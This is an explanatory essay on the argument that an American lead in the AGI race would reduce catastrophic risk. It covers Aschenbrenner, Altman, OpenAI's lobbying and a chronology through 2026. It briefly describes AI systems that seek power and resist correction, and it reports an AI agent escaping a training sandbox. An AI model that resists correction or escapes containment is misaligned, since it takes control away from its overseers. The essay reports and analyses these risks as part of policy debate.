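# Winning the AGI race as a remedy for catastrophic AI risk

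## What the argument claims and who makes it

According to the lead argument, very powerful artificial intelligence could be catastrophic, so the safest course is for the United States and its allies to build it first and stay well ahead of everyone else, which in practice means China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have made similar arguments. Many American politicians share the conclusion, though often without fearing a catastrophe.

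Critics reply that racing makes a catastrophe more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Both sides take the danger seriously and disagree mostly about questions of fact, such as whether China is racing at all and what a leading country would do with the time its lead gave it.

### The basic terms

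Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between superintelligence and people could be as wide as the gap between people and frogs.

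Politics has since made the second word ambiguous. In September 2026 the US administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to prefer the term. "Super Intelligence" can therefore mean any AI in official American usage, including today's chatbots.

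The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. An AI that can do an AI researcher's job can help build a successor that does the job better, and the loop repeats. This is called recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version is called an intelligence explosion. A company with one automated researcher can also run many copies at once, which adds to the effect. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, stresses how little anyone knows about the conditions such a loop needs or the limits it would hit. There is some evidence that the loop has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

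Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If alignment fails in a weak system, the developers can retrain it or switch it off. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. The standard reason to worry is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with somewhat wrong goals might seek both and resist correction.

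A decisive strategic advantage is a technological edge large enough for its holder to overpower every rival. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* ties it to "complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely use the phrase. Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage" and Amodei of "robust military superiority". Mateusz takes both to be the same idea in milder words.

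Compute is the chips and computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. US export controls on chips matter so much to the argument because chips are physical goods that a government can stop at a border. In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the US Senate, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up.

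Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much harder to guard. Whoever copies them has the model, so one successful theft could wipe out a lead that took years to build.

### The premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing, and Mateusz splits it into four theses. Neither list contains the step about safety that sets the lead argument apart from an ordinary bid for power. With that step put in, the argument needs six premises:

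1. Superintelligence is coming soon.
2. It could be catastrophic.
3. Whoever has it first gains great power over everyone else, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A rival is racing towards it, or soon will.
5. The rival's victory would be worse for the world than an American one, or the rival would build superintelligence less safely.
6. A lead buys time, and the leader will spend that time on safety.

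The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should get there first, by a wide margin.

The premise about timing mainly determines how urgent the matter is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have moved earlier quickly since then, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade. Someone who still held to the 2047 estimate could accept the other five premises and see no reason to hurry, because two decades leave a lot of time for diplomacy and alignment research.

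If superintelligence is not dangerous, the conclusion can still hold, but it needs a different argument. A country might want the power, but it would have no safety reason to hold anything back once it was ahead, and the sixth premise would be unnecessary.

The lead argument depends on all four remaining premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if superintelligence brings no lasting dominance, losing the race would be much less frightening, since the other nations could jointly hold out against the winner and perhaps catch up. The danger of losing control of the AI would not fall by as much. Mateusz observes that an AI system might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation and still be no use for reliably shifting the balance of power between states. That combination is about the worst one for the lead argument, because the country that races would take on the full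 risk without gaining the advantage it sought.

If no rival is racing, the United States could take its time, and an American sprint might persuade China to start one. Mateusz therefore states the race thesis in a demanding form, which requires racing to remain America's best option even after its rivals respond. Advocates more often say that China would race whatever America did. If that is true, American racing carries no added risk of provoking China.

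The premise about the rival's victory contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The political claim is that an authoritarian state would use superintelligence to dominate its own people and everyone else's. The technical claim is that such a state would build it less carefully. The political claim doesn't persuade someone who expects any builder to lose control, because they think it makes no difference who builds the system.

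The next premise, time for safety, explains why winning the race would reduce the risk. It assumes that the lead will be long enough to be useful and that the leader will slow down when nobody forces it to. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would leave room to pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

One common argument for saving the time for the end, rather than having everyone slow down now, is that alignment research depends on progress in AI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument before they criticise racing. On this view, researchers need powerful systems to study, since results from weak ones may not carry over, and they may also need powerful systems to help with the research. A few months working with a near-superhuman model could therefore be more useful than a much longer wait today.

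The argument claims both that a rival is racing and that the leader will have time to spare, and these claims are in tension. The closer China is, the stronger the reason to race, but the less time America would have to pause before China caught up. The argument works best if China is close enough to be a threat but far enough behind that America can pause without losing its lead. Whether this is the case is an empirical question, and the answer could change in a day if somebody stole the model weights.

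The six premises together do not quite establish the conclusion. Someone who grants them all could still prefer a treaty, or some form of mutual deterrence, if either would give the same protection at less risk. Aschenbrenner answers that the hope for a safety treaty is "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to break out.

### The two dangers it weighs

People use the phrase "AI risk" for two different dangers, and the lead argument depends on considering both. AI could escape control, or it could do exactly what a dictatorship wants. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police that never mutiny, and surveillance with lie detection good enough to find every dissenter. He argues that past dictatorships all ended, but one with these tools might not.

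Better alignment protects against the escape and does nothing to prevent the dictatorship. It may well make the dictatorship worse, since an obedient system is what a dictator needs. Racing also affects the two dangers differently, and a little notation helps to show how. Suppose that racing, compared with not racing, lowers the chance that a dictatorship wins by *q* and raises the chance that people lose control by *p*. Let *D* and *L* stand for how bad those two outcomes would be. Racing is then worth it only if

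*qD* > *pL*.

If losing control means human extinction, *L* is enormous, and even a small *p* can outweigh a large *q*. Many arguments about the race are disagreements over these four quantities. The bolder claim in the lead argument is that *p* is negative when the lead is long enough, because a country that is comfortably ahead can slow down at the dangerous moment, while two countries that are nearly level cannot. Winning by a wide margin would then reduce both dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead assume that racing sacrifices some safety for speed, so *p* is positive.

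The dictatorship feared in the speeches is nearly always China's. Mateusz lists another danger of a race, which is that superintelligence could end up with a small ruling group in America, made up of the government and the companies that built the system, and weaken the democracy the race was supposed to protect. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. He expects that anyone who held such power would struggle to resist using it, and he places his hope in the American constitutional tradition. So the political half of the fifth premise depends on a judgement about American institutions as well as Chinese ones.

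### Three groups who want to win

People who agree on very little else say that America must win the AI race.

People who argue for a lead think superintelligence could be catastrophic and see winning the race as the safeguard. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that America can "cash in" some of it for extra work on alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and in the next sentence called for AI development to slow down. Altman is also in this group. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he co-wrote in November 2026, describes countries' growing stake in building the most capable systems and also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

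Others want to win the race but dismiss the danger. In September 2026, Trump declared "I am the Hoax Buster," referring to the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues quote another of his slogans, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has published the same view at greater length. In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, the firm says the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not.

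A third group wants to win for reasons of trade or military strength and takes no view about superintelligence. In 2020 a report from the House Armed Services Committee urged the United States to focus on winning "the AI race". Mateusz notes that such talk was ambiguous for years, and that much of it may have meant "just another economic competition". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum exclude economic competition from their definition of racing to AGI. They say that a race needs a finishing line, and that competition over GDP has none. A country that falls behind in ordinary trade can catch up later.

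These groups are hard to separate in Washington policy debates because one speaker can move between them. Altman warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China overtake it. OpenAI has since cited the race with China in opposing certain copyright rules, which have very little to do with losing control of a superintelligence. A fairly reliable test is to ask what the speaker would do with a one-year lead. The lead argument requires using some of that time for safety, so someone unwilling to do that is making a different argument.

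### Chronology, 2024 to December 2026

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*.
- July 2024: Altman, in a newspaper op-ed, described a contest between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI".
- October 2024: Amodei, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.
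- July 2025: The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warned that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.
- July 2026: Staff at leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and Altman backed "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.
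- September 2026: Amodei published the first pacing essay. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).
- 14 September 2026: Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, while Altman again urged pacing, in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).
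- 23–25 September 2026: During Xi's state visit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."
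- 30 November 2026: Amodei called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement and put off training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Hours later Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

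## Aschenbrenner's case: a long American lead as the margin of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner self-published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, on 4 June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. He had been on the company's Superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak of information, which he disputes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. AI researchers already used the phrase "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but Aschenbrenner used it to mean that governments and investors needed to see how quickly AI was advancing, as Fortune (2025) explained.

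In September 2024 he founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests in AI. The fund made very large gains, partly with borrowed money, but in July 2026 it lost 67% of its value and sold most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel, as Sen and Saini reported for Reuters. It was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. By mid-November it managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, as Varun (2026) notes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

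So he has a lot of money at stake in one American lab. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already described him as the founder of an AGI investment firm less than three weeks after the essay came out. These financial interests are a reason to treat his forecasts with some care, but they don't affect whether his argument is valid.

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues against two camps. He credits the "doomers" with seeing AGI coming early, but he thinks their calls for an indefinite pause are unworkable and ignore the threat from dictatorships. He accuses the "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of denying the risks by denying AGI itself. His own position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must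 lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". He considers American leadership the only realistic path to safe AGI, and most of his safety reasoning defends that claim.

### Why two years and not two months

Aschenbrenner (2024) thinks alignment is unsolved. Developers steer today's models largely by having people judge their outputs, and people can't reliably judge work that is far beyond them. He calls controlling systems that advanced "a solvable problem", but says it could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion.

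The lead argument holds only if alignment is unsolved but solvable, and solving it takes months that a country in a close race doesn't have. America would not need the extra time if researchers had already solved alignment. If alignment is impossible, a lead would only postpone the disaster.

The intelligence explosion is the most dangerous period because of its speed. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million automated researchers making a decade's progress in a year. Systems could then go from roughly human level to well above it in a few months. A technique that kept the earlier systems under control might fail on the later ones, and the people in charge would have very little time to find out.

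In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he describes the kind of decision they would face. Some alignment measurements look ambiguous, and there are signs that the next generation of superintelligence might go wrong. Delaying the next training run by three months would give the team more confidence. But the latest intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He doesn't say what the right choice would be. A longer lead makes the delay easier to choose, at least if the weights are secure.

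Some simple arithmetic helps here. If a country is *T* months ahead and pauses for *d* months while its rival carries on as before, its lead afterwards is

*T* − *d*.

Aschenbrenner's example of a useful pause is six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead afterward, while one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Because he believes a lead of mere months could decide which country dominates the other, he predicts that with only a two-month lead America would "almost certainly race, no holds barred".

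A country can also use part of its lead for safety without stopping. Aschenbrenner suggests moving a large share of compute from making models more capable to alignment research. If that halved the speed of progress, doing it for a year would use up roughly the same six months of the lead.

A two-year lead could also let a country get through the wildest part of the intelligence explosion, which Aschenbrenner expects to take about a year, before its rival had started. In *Situational Awareness*, he is most afraid of two countries going through it together, only two months apart, each developing new weapons and fearing what the other was about to have.

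Aschenbrenner doesn't derive the two-year figure, and elsewhere in the essay he compares a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months. The exact number probably matters less than whether the lead is longer than the time alignment needs, and nobody knows how long that is. Two years is generous if the remaining work takes six months, but if it takes five years, the lead runs out first and the leader has to choose between losing its position and going ahead with a system it can't control.

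Aschenbrenner also wants time to deal with dangers other than loss of control. On what he calls the historical view, AGI's greatest existential risk is that it will let people invent new means of mass death. One of his examples is North Korea, whose biological weapons programme may be limited mainly by the skill of a small circle of scientists. Millions of stolen superintelligences would remove that limit. A pause for alignment research does nothing about this danger, because the systems would be doing what their users asked. He proposes that the leading country use its position to enforce rules on everybody else.

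### Dictatorship and error correction

A two-year Chinese lead would leave just as much time for alignment research as an American one. Aschenbrenner wants the lead to be American because he fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and generals may stage a coup. The robotic soldiers and police that Aschenbrenner imagines would do neither, so the ruler's values could become permanent, an outcome known as value lock-in.

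Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions, and he allows that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. But he cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the surveillance of ordinary citizens as reasons not to stake the world's future on that possibility.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", rather than arguing that America should win because its values are better. He thinks people should trust error correction, experiment and competition. A country can correct an error like slavery, which many of its most powerful people once defended, only if the people who think it is wrong are free to say so and to win. A dictator who could crush all dissent would end that process, and the dictator's mistakes would stay.

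This is a better argument than one from American virtue, because even someone who thinks America's present values are badly mistaken can accept it. But it applies to Americans too. A president or chief executive who could crush all opposition would end error correction just as surely as the Chinese Communist Party would. Aschenbrenner accepts at least part of this, since he thinks it "quite plausible" that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. The lab's head wouldn't need employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. That risk is one of his reasons for wanting the government to take charge, but this only moves the power to people who already command an army. He trusts the courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain them, but obedient robots would remove the last of these safeguards.

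### The deal with China

Aschenbrenner wants the race to end in a deal rather than conquest. The United States would offer the deal to China and its other adversaries once it was clear that America would win decisively. America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses of AI that could also serve military ends.

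The plan depends on making the offer once the rival country knows it has lost. Aschenbrenner thinks its leaders would then negotiate, because they would gain much less by holding out. If the race were still close, both sides would be tempted to break a treaty. The offer also gives the losing country's leaders a reason not to try something desperate, such as attacking American data centres.

Aschenbrenner models his plan on the history of nuclear weapons. For the inner circle of allies he cites the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, partly for their talent and chip factories and partly because allies would check America's use of its power. For other countries he cites Atoms for Peace, the American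 programme that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to have nuclear weapons. He calls this the only path shown to work, and notes that American military power ultimately stood behind it.

The nuclear history fits Aschenbrenner's plan less well than he suggests. America was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. Atoms for Peace followed in 1953 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, by which time five countries had tested a bomb and the two superpowers shared an interest in keeping others out. America therefore got a lasting agreement only once it had a rival of comparable strength, after its offer from a position of clear superiority had failed. Aschenbrenner could reply that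 superintelligence would give its owner far more power than a few early atomic bombs did, making a refusal harder to sustain. This reply depends on how decisive a lead of a year or two would be. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The promise of non-interference is also hard to reconcile with his fear of permanent dictatorship. A government's police and surveillance are internal affairs, so China's rulers could sign the deal and still build the state he describes if the shared technology were good enough. The deal would protect the rest of the world from them but might do very little for people in China.

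### Locked labs and domestic data centres

An American lead would not last if China could steal the labs' work, so Aschenbrenner's most urgent practical demand is for better security. In 2024 he thought that better algorithms might soon give American labs as much of an advantage as a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger, but that an insider could explain the essentials in a one-hour call. Unless the labs tightened security quickly, he expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and perhaps the model weights as well.

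Under the measures he proposes, researchers at AI companies would go through extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for handling state secrets, and have less freedom to leave. He has in mind the standard of security that protects the B-21 bomber, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could reach it without help from the intelligence agencies, since stealing the weights might become the top priority of China's spies.

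He also wants the largest data centres built in America rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money", by which he mainly means Middle Eastern ones. A host government could seize the machines or copy what is on them. He estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts of electricity. American generating capacity had hardly grown for a decade, so he wants the country to expand power production rapidly.

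### The Project

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to end up running the effort to build superintelligence, which he calls The Project, after the Manhattan Project. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He predicted that the government would grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and that The Project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers in a secure location and trillions of dollars from Congress.

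Dubach describes this as the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner says it need not be literal nationalisation. The labs might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Private companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed. He also wants more oversight than there was of the original Manhattan Project, which even the vice president didn't know about. He suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials.

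The Project matters to the safety argument because a national lead does not by itself let any one company slow down. America may be two years ahead of China while its leading companies are only weeks ahead of each other. A company that paused for six months would lose its place to another American company long before it lost it to a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner writes that Western labs would have to coordinate to use any of the lead to slow down, and that commercial competition could instead push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion. The Project would remove that competition by putting the labs under one chain of command. He considers ordinary regulation too slow because he expects the situation to change every week, and he compares managing it to fighting a war.

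He isn't confident that the government would do this well. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for initial funding of only $6,000 for his nuclear research, and that Leo Szilard, who had foreseen the bomb, thought government delays had set the project back at least a year. He calls the government's competence perhaps the most important open question, and he complained in 2024 that hardly anyone was working on it. Since then, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) has analysed a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and identified seven safety features that would reduce the risks.

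Aschenbrenner wrote that he had almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claim of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. But several of his forecasts have held up well. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted by Varun, credits him with predicting that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks, that Chinese spies would target AI companies and that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget.

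In December 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies competing openly, and the government had asked them for little more than voluntary commitments. The period in which Aschenbrenner expected The Project to start has not ended, but he now expects superintelligence sooner. In the essay he expected it by 2030. In a letter to his fund's investors dated 24 November 2026, he wrote that "full-on superintelligence" would arrive in 2028, Dina reported. He had wanted the government to step in a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to give it time to secure the labs and build a working organisation. If the new date is right, most of that time has already gone.

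### A narrow win

Aschenbrenner wants America to win with a long lead. A narrow win, he writes, would probably be "a pyrrhic victory", because the struggle would have brought the world to the edge of destroying itself. In a close race, America and China would both rush through the intelligence explosion without stopping to check their systems, and their new weapons would repeatedly upset the balance between them. Each would also have a strong motive to strike first, before the other gained a permanent lead.

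This makes his argument more conditional than its slogans suggest, because he defends racing only as a means to a long lead. By his reasoning, American effort makes the world safer if it stretches the lead from one year to two, but it could make the world more dangerous if China responds by speeding up and the lead shrinks to a few months. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about the two-month case and conclude that America should avoid a close race.

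He rejects that conclusion because he thinks China will make an all-out attempt at AGI once its leaders see what is at stake, and because he has no faith in a treaty. On those assumptions, a close race can happen whether or not America wants one, and America can only try to lengthen its lead. He calls a healthy lead for the democracies the main hope, and "perhaps the only" one. He offers no other plan in case America does everything he asks and is still only two months ahead.

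## Altman's contest between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI"

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wanted every government to regulate it, ideally in a way that held back bad actors and helped good ones. Ten months after the February post, he and Elon Musk founded OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of one of his interviews.

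Altman continued to warn about AI after ChatGPT made him famous. In January 2023 he said it would be "lights-out for all of us" if AI went badly, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*. In May 2023 he asked a Senate panel for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and revoke licences where necessary. Developers would have to satisfy the government before they went ahead. Altman brought up China at that hearing, mainly as a reason to regulate carefully.

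In the same month, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They thought it would be risky and difficult to prevent superintelligence altogether, because the benefits were so large, the costs were falling and more groups were trying to build it. Stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Someone who believes this starts to see the choice of who builds superintelligence as the main thing left to influence.

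### The op-ed of July 2024

Altman took that step in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post op-ed of 25 July 2024. He described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits around the world. In the other, authoritarian "nations or movements" use AI to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. America was ahead, but he called its continued leadership "far from guaranteed". He cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world.

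He expected authoritarian winners to keep most of the medical and scientific benefits to themselves. They would also make companies hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build better cyberweapons. To prevent this, he wanted a coalition under American leadership, and he made four proposals:

1. AI companies and the government should protect data centres against hackers who want to steal model weights or training data.
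2. Policymakers should help companies build far more data centres and power plants, and the country should train more AI researchers and engineers.
3. The United States should clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules, and settle which chips, data and code other countries' data centres may hold.
4. The world should develop norms for AI, with a particular focus on safety and on poorer countries, and America should keep talking to China about them.

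Altman offered several models for the last of these but didn't choose between them. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities, and another was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. A third would link the new national AI safety institutes and add a fund to help countries buy compute if they accepted "democratic AI protocols". These bodies would have very different powers. An inspectorate might catch a country building something dangerous, while a body like ICANN mostly keeps a shared system in order.

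The op-ed came out seven weeks after *Situational Awareness*. Like Aschenbrenner, Altman wants better security for model weights, much more electricity and an alliance of democracies. But Aschenbrenner wants the lead because it would give researchers time to solve alignment, and Altman doesn't make that argument. Altman mentions safety in his fourth proposal, and near the end he writes that the world can't minimise AI's risks unless the democratic vision prevails, but he doesn't explain how its victory would reduce them. He never mentions superintelligence or the possibility that people might lose control of AI, and he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which don't pose that risk.

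In the op-ed, Altman therefore argues for a lead without making the safety argument for one. He includes the premises about a rival, power and the harm that a rival's victory would do, but omits the premises that superintelligence could be catastrophic and that a lead gives time for safety work. His only advice on what America should do with a lead is how to keep it.

"No third option" is also hard to reconcile with what Altman had written in 2015, when his greatest fear was an outcome in which no government wins. Leaving that outcome out makes speed look much better, because if the only possibilities are a democratic victory and an authoritarian one, anything that helps America reduces the danger. In the notation of the first section, Altman counted *qD*, the benefit of making a dictatorship's victory less likely, but left out *pL*, the harm of making loss of control more likely.

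Critics noticed other gaps. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety legislation, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought the op-ed "falls short of addressing the full scope" of the problem. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies but did not mention AI companies taking it from the people who created it. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes her and Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to make the AI industry a "national champion". Bade said that every emerging technology industry tells the government it is essential to American power and should therefore get subsidies.

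Bade's objection applies best to the second proposal, since OpenAI needs data centres and power plants whoever wins the race. It applies less well to the first, because Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI on bad terms, wanted even stricter security than Altman did.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI came to frame its lobbying around the contest with China. On 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House 15 pages of proposals for its AI Action Plan. He wrote that the release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had shown that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

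The first request was for relief from state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills since the start of the year, and Lehane argued that China gained from them because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies. He proposed replacing these laws with a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information with the federal government and could let it test their models. In return, they would get liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The governor had vetoed it in 2024.

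This was nearly the opposite of what Altman had asked the Senate for less than two years earlier. He had "begged for AI regulation many times", as Fortune (2025) put it, and now his company wanted protection from it. OpenAI in effect treated both the Chinese Communist Party and the California legislature as threats to freedom. It described its aim as "freedom of intelligence", meaning that people should be free to benefit from AI without interference from autocratic powers or from "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

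Lehane made a similar argument about copyright. He said Chinese developers would train on whatever data they liked, so the race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted works. But this kind of argument works against any burdensome rule that China lacks, including one that makes companies stop and check whether a system is safe. Anyone who accepts it in general must reject the last step of the lead argument, in which the leader accepts a burden that its rival doesn't.

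The dangers the submission discusses are all things that hostile people might do with AI. Lehane wanted the government to help companies deal with cyberattacks, industrial espionage and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Like Altman in the op-ed, he left out loss of control, although he wrote that the American industry was approaching AGI.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on winning the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system requiring companies to get prior government approval would be, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman still said he favoured some regulation, but the system he rejected was a form of licensing.

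The day before the hearing, his company had announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps foreign governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services. OpenAI said the programme would spread democratic AI in coordination with the US government. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. On 22 May OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would run it. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

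### What makes AI democratic

In the op-ed, democratic AI mostly means AI that democracies build. Lehane's submission defines it more precisely, by three principles: there should be a free market in AI; developers and users should be able to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow sensible safety standards; and governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

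These principles are closer to what political theorists would call liberal principles, which protect people from the state. None of them concerns voting or whether the public has a say in what companies build. An absolute monarchy could satisfy the first two. The third is more demanding, and it applies to every government, so an American administration that used AI to watch its opponents would violate it.

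Lehane also proposed sorting countries into three tiers for access to American AI. He adapted the tiers from the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports by country and which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. The top tier would include American allies and other countries that committed to using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens" and posed little risk of passing chips to China. The middle tier would include only countries with a record of letting restricted technology leak. The bottom tier, China and its few close partners, would get no access. A country's form of government doesn't directly decide its tier, so a monarchy could qualify for the top tier if it made the commitment and posed little risk of passing on chips.

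The Abu Dhabi project is therefore more awkward for the op-ed's version of the contest than for Lehane's. Critics object that a company can't claim to be saving the world from authoritarian AI while building one of its largest data centres with an authoritarian government. Aschenbrenner's security worries about Middle Eastern data centres also apply. OpenAI replies that the alternative is worse. Lehane wrote that if America didn't quickly direct the available money towards democratic AI, it would go to "projects backed and shaped by the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party).

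This is a serious strategic answer, because the UAE has the money and energy to build data centres with another partner, and an American operator gives Washington some influence over what happens in them. But the argument is about which great power the UAE aligns with, and is no reason to expect Emiratis to have more freedom, or more say over AI, than before. It also depends on calling AI democratic because of who supplies it, and that sense of the word offers the least protection from the surveillance and repression Altman described in 2024.

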